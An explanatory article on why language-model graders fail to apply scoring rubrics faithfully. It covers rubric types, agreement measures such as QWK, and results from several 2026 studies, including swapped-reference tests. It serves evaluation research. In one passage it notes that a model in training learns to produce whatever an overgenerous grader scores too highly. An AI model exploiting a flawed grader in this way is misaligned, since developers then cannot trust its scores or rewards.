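# Why language models fail to follow detailed grading rubrics

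## How does a language model grade with a rubric, and how are its errors measured?

A rubric is a written standard for scoring work. It lists criteria, which are requirements that each get their own verdict or score, and usually attaches levels or points to them. Some rubrics include a reference answer, which is an official or exemplary answer to the question. Rubrics come from education, where they are meant to get different people to score the same essay alike.

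Since about 2023, people have increasingly used language models for this scoring. A model that does this is called a grader (or a "judge" or "autorater" in research papers), and a human who scores the same work is called a rater. Graders are fast and cheap, but they skip criteria, apply criteria that aren't in the rubric, and use the score scale differently from raters, often while giving a tidy explanation for every point.

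Much of the work that grading models score comes from other models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Doctors could hardly check every new model's answers against that many criteria, so a language model does it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grading instructions to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries against 41,180 criteria, sending each criterion to the model GPT-4.1 in a separate request.

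Developers also use graders in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model in training wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific prompt, and the rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers against a rubric of 7 to 20 items specific to that prompt. A grader's mistakes do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader scores too highly. Rubrics are also written in ordinary prose, unlike tests in code, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that any ambiguity in that prose affects the training too.

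Schools are more cautious. The Singapore education ministry's tool Markly drafts comments on pupils' essays, and teachers review, edit or reject the drafts before pupils see them. Markly can also give grades, but *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes an English teacher who leaves that feature off and grades the final work without AI. *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) comes as universities look for ways to relieve the pressure on their markers.

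### A worked example

Take a school question: why is it summer in the north when it is winter in the south? A pupil writes:

> The Earth has a tilt. In June the north leans towards the sun so it gets more direct light and its hot there. The south leans away so its winter. Thats why.

The teacher's rubric has four criteria and five points.

| Criterion | Possible verdicts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tilt: mentions that Earth's axis has a tilt | met / not met | 1 |
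| 2. Sunlight: links summer to more direct light or longer days | met / not met | 1 |
| 3. Distance: rules out distance from the Sun as the cause | met / not met | 1 |
| 4. Clarity of the explanation | 0 unclear, 1 partly clear, 2 clear | 0–2 |

The teacher also supplies a reference answer: "Earth's axis has a tilt. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun and gets more direct light for more hours a day, while the southern hemisphere leans away. Distance is not the cause, since Earth is farthest from the Sun in July." On a plain reading, the pupil earns the points for tilt and sunlight, misses the one for distance, and gets 2 for clarity, for a total of 4 out of 5.

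To have a model grade with a rubric, a program sends it one block of text containing the instructions, the question, the rubric, the reference answer if there is one, and the pupil's work. The model is usually a general-purpose one with no prior knowledge of the rubric, and it interprets the rubric anew with each request. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, scored 1,000 school essays this way with 18 models. Their instructions told the model to act as an expert essay rater and use only the rubric provided. The official rubric and the essay followed, and the model had to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a short rationale. The request in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, puts a reference solution between the task and the candidate's solution.

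Both a program and a person must be able to read the model's output. In the seasons example, the output would be four labelled verdicts, each with a sentence of explanation. BenGER's software retries any output that does not fit the required format and records a failure if it still cannot read the result. Some systems enforce the format through constrained decoding, which restricts the model at each step to tokens (the word fragments it writes in) that keep the output within the format. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, adds a third verdict, "cannot assess", for work that gives the grader no basis for judgment. It also requires an explanation with every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are rationalizations after the fact, so a plausible sentence about the missing distance point does not prove that the model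 looked for it.

Turning verdicts into a score is a separate step. Models sometimes add up wrongly, so Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, recommends leaving the sum to code. Under HealthBench's rule, described in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points and limited to the range 0 to 1. By that rule the pupil scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the rubric had a fifth criterion worth −2 for claiming that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, and the pupil had made that claim, the score would be (4 − 2)/5, or 0.4. Under the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so this pupil would fail on the same verdicts,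 without any error by the grader.

### Kinds of rubric and ways of applying them

A holistic rubric describes each level of quality as a whole and yields one overall score, like the 1-to-6 scale for the school essays. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. A checklist, which Chen and colleagues call an atomic rubric, breaks the assessment down further into yes-or-no statements, so the grader judges only whether something is present, not how good it is.

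A criterion can be binary, meaning the work either meets it or does not, or ordinal, meaning it has ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. The seasons rubric is analytic, with three binary criteria and one ordinal criterion for clarity.

Graders and raters tend to agree more on yes-or-no checklist items, but Nagl observes that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. If clarity became a yes-or-no item, two raters who now differ between "partly clear" and "clear" might both tick yes. A partly clear answer would then get the same score as a clear one.

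The criteria can also be sent to the model separately or together. In per-criterion grading, the model gets each criterion in a separate request, along with the work. In whole-rubric grading, it gets all the criteria in one request. This does not make the rubric holistic, because the model can still return one verdict per criterion, as it did in the whole-rubric tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). For each pupil, the seasons rubric takes four requests with per-criterion grading and one with whole-rubric grading.

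The extra requests are meant to reduce two effects. The first is the halo effect, long known from research on human raters, in which a general impression of the work pulls the scores on separate criteria together. For example, a model may give credit for the distance point because the pupil explains the tilt confidently, even though the pupil never mentions distance. The second is rubric interference, in which the verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are in the same request. Separate requests prevent interference but can't fully prevent the halo effect, because the model still reads the whole answer each time.

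A single overall rating sometimes works better than separate verdicts on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compared a weighted sum of binary verdicts with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the grader gave after reading all the criteria and their importance. Models trained with the single rating were stronger overall, but the weighted sum shows which criteria a response lost points on.

### Four ways a score goes wrong

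A grader can omit a criterion. If it is asked for one overall mark, it might praise the pupil's explanation and return 5 out of 5 without ever checking the distance point.

A grader can also use a substituted criterion, which is either a standard that affects the score but is not in the rubric, or a weight that differs from the rubric's. For example, the pupil left out three apostrophes, but the rubric does not cover punctuation, so a grader that lowers clarity to 1 because of them is using a substituted criterion. So is a grader that applies the right four criteria but lets the sunlight point decide nearly the whole mark.

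A grader can also misuse the scale. It looks at the right things and may even rank the pupils correctly, but its scores mean something different from the raters' scores. Severity is a systematic tendency to score lower or higher than the reference. Score compression is a tendency to crowd scores into the middle, as when a grader gives nearly everyone a 1 for clarity, whether their writing is clear or muddled.

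Finally, a grader can give different scores to the same work, because language models choose their words partly at random. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna make the same 82 judgments on ordered scales twice, and 11 of the verdicts changed.

A single wrong score rarely reveals which of these errors occurred. Suppose the pupil gets 1 for clarity where 2 was right. The cause could be missing apostrophes, a reluctance to give top levels, or random variation on that run, and it takes further requests to tell which. If repeated runs alternate between 1 and 2, the grader is inconsistent. If the score is stable but rises once someone corrects the punctuation, the grader was substituting punctuation for clarity. If hardly any pupil gets a 2, reluctance to give top levels is the more likely cause. These errors need different remedies. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, for example,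 but doesn't remove a stable penalty for missing apostrophes.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, divide the problems a little differently, into three bottlenecks. In "rubric execution drift", the model's interpretation of the same rubric shifts between requests as the wording, order of criteria or output format changes. "Human-scale misalignment" covers severity and compression. "Unverifiable score attribution" means giving a score without evidence that anyone can check against the text. This isn't strictly a scoring error, since an unsupported score may still be right, but it is why omissions and substitutions so often go unnoticed. Hong and colleagues therefore make the grader cite passages that a program can look up in the work.

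### Following the rubric and agreeing with raters

Identifying any of the four failures requires a right answer to compare with. This can be the score that follows from applying the written criteria correctly, or the score that human raters gave. Most studies use the human raters' scores because they are available and easy to count. But a grader can agree with the raters without following the rubric, and vice versa.

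This is because raters also rely on conventions that aren't in the rubric. For example, the teachers at the pupil's school might give 2 for clarity only to answers that use the word "hemisphere". A rater from the school would then give the pupil 1 because the answer lacks that word. If a grader follows the rubric's text and gives 2, the study counts its score as an error. It would count a score of 1 as correct even if the grader gave it because of the apostrophes.

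Nagl makes the same distinction for law exams. Research on language technology usually treats an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade, whereas examination law treats a grade as the application of a stated standard, with reasons that the candidate can contest. German courts, for instance, do not allow examiners to mark a defensible solution as wrong merely because it departs from the expected one. Human graders also disagree widely. When 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, with a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Nagl also cites a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners read a rule differently where the grading regulation was silent. Of 26 graders, 22 scored in or near the majority's reading and none reproduced the minority's,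 which was also defensible. Comparison with the majority's grades makes those 22 look more accurate than the rest, although the regulation did not settle which reading was correct.

Unwritten conventions may explain some large gaps elsewhere. In a set of essays by learners of English, raters gave the top two of five levels 36.3% of the time. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main test, none of the three language models gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters used conventions missing from the models' criteria, but they inferred this from the errors afterwards and call it exploratory. A result from Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers, is evidence against this explanation. Given the same criteria, Decider in its best configuration matched the human scores about as often as individual raters matched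 one another. A general tendency to avoid high levels would also fit the three language models' scores.

In the school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, human scores correlated more strongly with length (rank correlation 0.73) than the models' scores did (median 0.42). Longer essays may be better developed, which a rubric can legitimately reward, or length itself may impress tired raters. Either way, a grader tuned to match those raters will learn to favour length.

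Agreement among graders is even weaker evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models agreed with one another more than with the human scores on all seven sets with ordered scales. Researchers can instead test graders on work whose correct score is known in advance. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, included an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers among the work to grade. The empty sheet received zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks. These sheets test only the ends of the scale, not the middle, where most pupils are.

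### Measures of agreement

For ordered scores the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and makes large disagreements cost more than small ones:

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D_{\text{observed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k-g_k)^2, \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}(h_k-g_l)^2$$

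Here $n$ is the number of works, and $h_k$ and $g_k$ are the scores that the human rater and the grader gave to work $k$. The observed term is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same work. The chance term is the average squared difference over every pairing of a rater's score with a grader's score, including scores for different works. This is the value we would expect if each kept the same overall mix of scores but their scores were unrelated. Because the differences are squared, a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

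Suppose raters give five essays the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Grader A gives 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and grader B gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Each matches the raters once and is off by one level four times, so the average squared difference is 4/5, or 0.8, for both. The chance term is the average squared difference over all 25 pairings of a rater's score with a grader's score, which is 100/25 = 4.0 for A and 60/25 = 2.4 for B. A's QWK is therefore 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80, and B's is 1 − 0.8/2.4 = 0.67.

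| | Raters | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Exact matches | – | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| QWK | – | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| QWK after adding 1 to every score | – | 0.94 | 0.47 |

A is severe, so adding a point to each of its scores makes four of the five match the raters' scores. B has the right average but compresses the scale, so adding a point makes its scores worse. Doubling each score's distance from 3 helps B, giving 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, with a QWK of 0.89. Little further improvement is possible, because B gave a 3 to essays that the raters scored 2, 3 and 4, and no rule that uses only B's scores can separate them. Mapping a grader's scores onto the human scale using a set of human-scored work is called calibration.

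QWK alone would not have shown which correction to use. A passes the 0.70 threshold that Rangel and Davalos give for operational essay scoring, despite being wrong on four essays out of five, and B narrowly fails it with just as many misses of the same size. They therefore also report the average signed difference and the spread of scores. Neither is enough by itself. One of their models, Kimi-K2.6, was only 0.01 points below the raters on average, yet it compressed the scale like all the others. Ordinary correlation is more forgiving than QWK because it ignores severity. Nagl points out that a grader can correlate perfectly with the raters while putting every grade three points too high. This does not affect a ranking, but it does affect who passes an exam.

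Two other common coefficients are the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha. The ICC, in the form that Lin uses, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the works rather than from who graded them. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with either categories or ordered levels.

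These coefficients all depend on how much the graded work varies. Lin had six graders score answers to exam questions and found an ICC of 0.466 for questions whose source published no rubric, compared with 0.94 or more for the others. In absolute terms, the graders disagreed roughly as much on those questions as on the ones with detailed rubrics. The ICC was low because they gave every answer to those questions nearly the same mark, which left almost no real differences between answers to measure.

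The simplest measure for binary criteria is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but a grader can get high accuracy without evaluating the answer. If 90 of 100 criteria are met, a grader that always says "met" is 90% accurate. *Does the Citation Matter?* instead uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of the true cases that it finds. The grader that always says "met" gets 0.95 on "met", zero on "not met", and 0.47 overall.

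## How accurately do current models apply a rubric?

Published results range from near-perfect agreement with human raters to little better than chance. Much of the spread comes from what the criterion requires and whether the grader has a reference answer.

### Exam questions with official answers

The most favourable evidence comes from Lin, who used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Sol, a top-tier OpenAI model at the time, extracted the official answers and scoring criteria from the published papers. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model reasons before answering. Each of these six combinations of model and effort level also graded all the answers three times.

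Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders for only 0.2%. Part of the 95.6% is due to some questions being harder than others, but the six graders' average scores all fell within 0.012 of their common mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. More reasoning effort raised Luna's exam results from 0.79 to 0.93, but it changed the scores that the models gave as graders by at most 0.006. Lin also tested two models that cost more, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as graders. Their scores were at least as close to the cheaper graders' consensus as those graders' own scores were. The graders didn't seem to reward length, since Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's and earned almost the same average score.

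Lin next removed parts of the rubric to find out which mattered. The same six graders rescored the same answers to the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria. Their reliability (ICC) was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria or levels. Without any of these, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Reasoning effort also began to matter, since a grader without the official answer has to solve the question itself. The spread of scores shrank by about two thirds on questions that the graders could only check against the official answer, but did not shrink on a mathematics question that they could solve themselves.

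Graders can agree almost perfectly without seeing the written criteria, so high agreement is no evidence that they used them. In the seasons example, a grader with only the teacher's reference answer could work out that the pupil should have mentioned tilt, sunlight and distance, but not that clarity is worth two points. If its totals were still close to the other graders', the agreement figure would not show that it didn't know about the clarity points. The criteria may have made a small difference in Lin's test, because the graders' scores for the same answer were slightly closer together when they had the criteria.

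The test had only 12 questions, and only five clearly separated strong answers from weak ones. Three of the 12 were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the graders with no standard. The essays got nearly the same marks whatever guidance the graders had. Without human raters, Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not judge prose. Most answers were strong, with the best writer averaging 93%, so the graders were rarely tested on half-right work.

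### Single yes-or-no criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on single binary criteria, such as whether a response keeps to a required format. Pan and colleagues began with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked. Four models judged each response against its full list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models read the four models' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 on which these two agreed became the hard set.

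The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing gives 50%.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

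These figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary criteria, because even the easy set contains only items on which the four models initially disagreed. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But o3 was one of the two models that decided the hard labels, which may have inflated its score. When two people checked 160 labels from both sets, they agreed with 85.0% of them, so a grader that judged as they did would score only about 85%.

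The choice of grader mattered far more when Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade one small model's responses to a separate benchmark than it did in Lin's study. The graders judged each criterion in a separate request and reasoned before each verdict, but the resulting scores still ranged from 62% to 74%. The most likely explanation is that these graders had no reference answer and had to work out what would satisfy each criterion, whereas Lin's could compare an answer with the official one.

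Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models in September and October 2026 on 5,003 judgments from nine sets of work that people had already scored. Two of the sets use binary criteria. On chemistry students' answers, where a criterion is met if the answer contains a particular point, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the right verdict 76% to 79% of the time. On chatbot replies from HealthBench, they were right 70% to 80% of the time. Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, which both return probabilities instead of text, did about as well, with a best result of 81%.

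Doctors don't fully agree about the HealthBench criteria either. On the 50 judgments made by at least three physicians, an individual physician matched the majority of the others 87.3% of the time, and the sample was too small to show that any grader was worse than a physician. But some graders leaned strongly toward rejecting criteria. Luna rejected 40% of those the physicians considered met, and Gemini rejected 19%. If Luna were the grader, the chatbots would appear to meet 40% of the criteria overall, compared with 54% by the physicians' count.

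Graders and human annotators agree more often when the criterion concerns an event in a log. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, they agreed on 95.7% of criteria across 100 recorded tasks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as QWK does but weights all disagreements equally, was 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for graders that checked an agent's subgoals one at a time using grading notes. The researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which somewhat inflates those kappas.

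Models do not always apply binary criteria accurately. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses seven such criteria to evaluate replies to users who show signs of psychosis, including whether a reply validates a delusion or stigmatizes the user. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across combinations of model and criterion. The average over the criteria was 0.75 for Gemini and 0.56 for Kimi.

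### Partial credit and ordered levels

Models grade less accurately when they have to recognise partial credit. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of pupils' short science answers with three versions of the human labels. With two labels, correct and incorrect, Qwen 2.5-72B matched the human label 76% of the time. With five, which include partially correct, contradictory and irrelevant, it matched 57% of the time. Accuracy would fall somewhat anyway because more labels allow more errors, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model most often confused "correct" with "partially correct", in both directions, and was lenient overall. It also often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct.

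Qwen 2.5 is an old model, and the five labels are categories, not steps on one scale. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) got much better results with three ordered levels. The benchmark examines which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an AI agent's actions favour. Each criterion is scored 0, 1 or 2, with a description of the behaviour that earns each score. Three psychologists scored 100 records of agents at work, and the grader's score exactly matched the human score on 91.8% of the 1,080 items. When the grader reran the same gradings five times, 94.8% of the item scores agreed exactly. When it disagreed with the psychologists, it most often gave full credit, a 2, where they had given a 1 for a partly met criterion.

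The psychologists in this comparison had unusually strict instructions to apply the rubric exactly as written, add no criteria of their own, and record evidence for every score. Before the scoring, Dong and colleagues also had psychologists proofread the rubrics and rewrite unsound items. This left little room for unwritten conventions, which may explain much of the difference from the results on Rao and Callison-Burch's seven sets with ordered levels. The human scores in those sets come from earlier projects, whose raters had their own instructions and sometimes their own training.

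The table gives the results for the seven sets. "Between graders" is the average QWK among Jev and the three language models. "With human scores" is their average QWK with the human score, which is usually the mean of several raters' scores. The last column compares one human rater with the others.

| Work | Exact matches, language models | QWK between graders | QWK with human scores | QWK, one rater with the others |
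|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 14–30% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 58–61% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 47–57% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 39–55% | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to Reddit questions | 65–72% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about facts | 59–66% | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats with personas | 58–61% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

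Accuracy is by far the lowest on the essays, but some of the shortfall comes from rounding. Each essay had two raters, and 47% of the average scores fell halfway between two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. If they had rounded down, Gemini's exact matches would have risen from 30% to 58% and Luna's from 14% to 29%.

On four of the six sets with a figure in the last column, the graders agreed with the human scores better than a single rater agreed with the other raters. The comparison slightly favours the graders, because the scores they are compared with are averaged over one more rating and so are less noisy. Even so, agreement on these sets is low partly because people disagree about what makes a chatbot interesting or a dialogue coherent.

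Two of the exact-match figures are also less impressive than they look. For the assistants' replies, always giving each criterion its most common score would have matched 60% of the human scores, more than any of the three language models did. For the Reddit questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the answer would have matched 68%.

### Shared errors and panels of graders

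The higher agreement between graders in the table could arise without shared mistakes about particular pieces of work, for instance if all the graders were a level too severe. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore checked whether the graders went wrong on the same items. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set, 84 in total, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. They estimated that 50.3% would do so by chance, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer on other work with the same criterion and human score.

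The pattern held for Decider's most confident errors, of which 86.5% were repeats compared with an expected 47.9%, but it did not hold on the learner essays. It also held for Jev's errors when the language models used more reasoning effort, and when Rao and Callison-Burch replaced those models with more expensive ones from the same companies.

A panel of graders helps less when the graders make the same errors. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time on a binary criterion. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to about 90%. If all three are wrong on the same answers, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the second and third graders add expense without improving accuracy. The real results were close to the second case. The middle score of the three language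 models did not beat the best single grader on any of the nine sets. On the learner essays, it did 12.8 points worse than Gemini alone because the two less accurate models outvoted Gemini.

Pan and colleagues found something similar while choosing how to label their benchmark. When their four models disagreed on a criterion, a majority vote matched the human verdict 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone matched it 79.9% of the time. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. Unanimity can therefore be good evidence for criteria about following instructions, where people can usually settle what counts as compliance, but it is much weaker evidence when the models share a reading of the rubric that human raters don't.

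Repeated runs of one model have the same limitation. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and kept only the labels with a large enough majority. With five possible labels, raising the required majority from 55% to 95% cut the share of answers that kept a label from 93% to 54%, but accuracy on those answers rose only from 59% to 64%. The model made most of its errors consistently across runs.

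Some of these shared "errors" may be the raters' mistakes. One answer in the Reddit set falsely states that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters called the answer entirely accurate, while every grader chose "partially accurate", which the rubric's text supports, and Gemini identified the false claim in its explanation. Raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors for which several raters' scores are available. But rater mistakes can't explain all the shared errors. In a separate sample of 12 confident errors on HealthBench, the physicians had been unanimous on 11, and the language models still repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 32 of 36 cases, when 10 would be expected by chance.

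### Which criteria do models grade well?

For the learner essays, the same raters and models scored the same essays on every criterion, so only the criterion changes. On cohesion, the three language models matched the human score 36% to 45% of the time, close to the 45% agreement between the two raters. On grammar, the models matched it 2% to 19% of the time, while the raters agreed 50% of the time. The cohesion levels mention features a reader can find in the text, such as transitional words. The grammar levels differ only in quantity, from errors "throughout" to "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no" errors. How many errors count as "some" depends on what one expects from a teenager learning English, and the raters had training on that. This explanation is exploratory too, and with six criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch can't rule out that other differences between the criteria explain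 the results.

Other criteria in their study fit the same explanation. For the assistants' replies, the graders agreed well with people about the amount of detail (QWK 0.58 to 0.69) and poorly about correctness, coherence and complexity (0.33 at most). The graders did worst on a criterion that consists only of the statement "The system discusses topics in depth" and the levels "no", "somewhat" and "yes". Each language model matched the human score on one dialogue out of 25.

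Agreement on subjective qualities was also modest in two other studies. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer useful help beyond what the user asked for, reports a QWK of about 0.50 between GPT-5.4 and crowd workers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and graders rated 300 replies on five traits. Agreement on single replies was moderate for guardedness (ICC 0.51) and verbosity (0.45), and almost absent for boldness (0.16) and deference (0.12). Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models improved agreement substantially. A grader that is unreliable on single replies may therefore still be usable for comparing models, but not for marking one pupil's essay.

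Concrete wording doesn't help if the model can't carry out the check. In Pan and colleagues' breakdown by type of criterion, four graders averaged about 81% accuracy on both required order and quantity limits, and about 76% on whether a response stays in an assigned role. The differences between models were much larger. On required order alone, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%.

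Models are thus most dependable on criteria about something a reader can point to in the work, especially when they have an official answer or a description of the evidence for each level. In the seasons rubric, tilt, sunlight and distance are such criteria. Clarity is the weak criterion because the rubric doesn't define how a "partly clear" explanation differs from a "clear" one, so a teacher and a grader could both follow it faithfully and give different scores.

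## Does the verdict change when the rubric or the reference answer changes?

Agreement between graders can't show that they use the rubric. A more direct test is to grade the same work against a different rubric or reference answer. If the verdict depends on the standard, it should change too.

In the seasons example, the pupil never mentions distance, so the answer does not meet the criterion "rules out distance from the Sun as the cause". If the teacher replaces that criterion with "does not mention distance from the Sun", the same answer meets it. A grader that still returns "not met" has misread the new criterion or is using some other standard, such as a general idea of what a good answer on the seasons contains. The teacher can also keep the original criterion, add "It's not because we are nearer the Sun" to the pupil's answer, and check whether the verdict changes to "met".

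*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), an open-source library for testing graders, includes this second test as "label flip", which rewrites an answer so that it clearly violates the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. The library also makes edits that should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines. Graders need to pass both kinds of test, because a grader that gives every answer full marks is useless even though its verdict never changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that research on graders has adopted stability tests and neglected tests where the verdict should change.

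### Swapped reference answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answer to each question with a false one. The questions came from four collections: SciQ (science), NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). In a random swap, the replacement was an answer of the same type from another question in the collection, so a person replaced a person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, and they kept it only if none of their 13 graders marked it correct.

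GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings of reference and answer. In one example, the question is what series of things makes up Iceland.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| volcanoes (original) | volcanoes | correct |
| volcanoes (original) | glaciers | incorrect |
| glaciers (swapped) | volcanoes | incorrect |
| glaciers (swapped) | glaciers | correct |

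The grading instructions define a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and does not contradict it. The task is therefore little more than matching. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy separately for the original and swapped references and subtract:

$$A_r=\frac{k_{r,o}+k_{r,s}}{2N},\qquad \text{gap}=A_o-A_s$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r$ is the reference in use, either original ($o$) or swapped ($s$). When the grader uses reference $r$, $k_{r,o}$ is the number of correct verdicts on answers that match the original reference, and $k_{r,s}$ is the number on answers that match the swapped one. A grader that follows whatever reference it gets has a gap of zero.

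These are the results for nine of the graders on science questions with random swaps. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references by pairing.

| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference | Rejects the true answer, as it should | Accepts the matching answer, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
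| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o scored 49.8% by rejecting nearly everything, not by guessing. A grader that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would get both pairings wrong, because it would accept the true answer and reject the matching one. GPT-4o instead behaved as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Qwen-3-4B-think made the opposite mistake and usually accepted an answer that was true or matched the reference. Both models used truth as a substituted criterion, since the instructions ask only for a match.

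Among models that reason before they answer, those with greater capacity lost far fewer points in Lee and colleagues' table, which contradicts their conclusion that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. Qwen-3-4B-think lost 40.0 points, Qwen-3-30B-think lost 13.8 and GPT-5 lost 2.3. Bigger models were slightly worse only among those without a reasoning stage, where Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and Qwen-3-4B lost 44.3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so a current grader may have very little of this problem.

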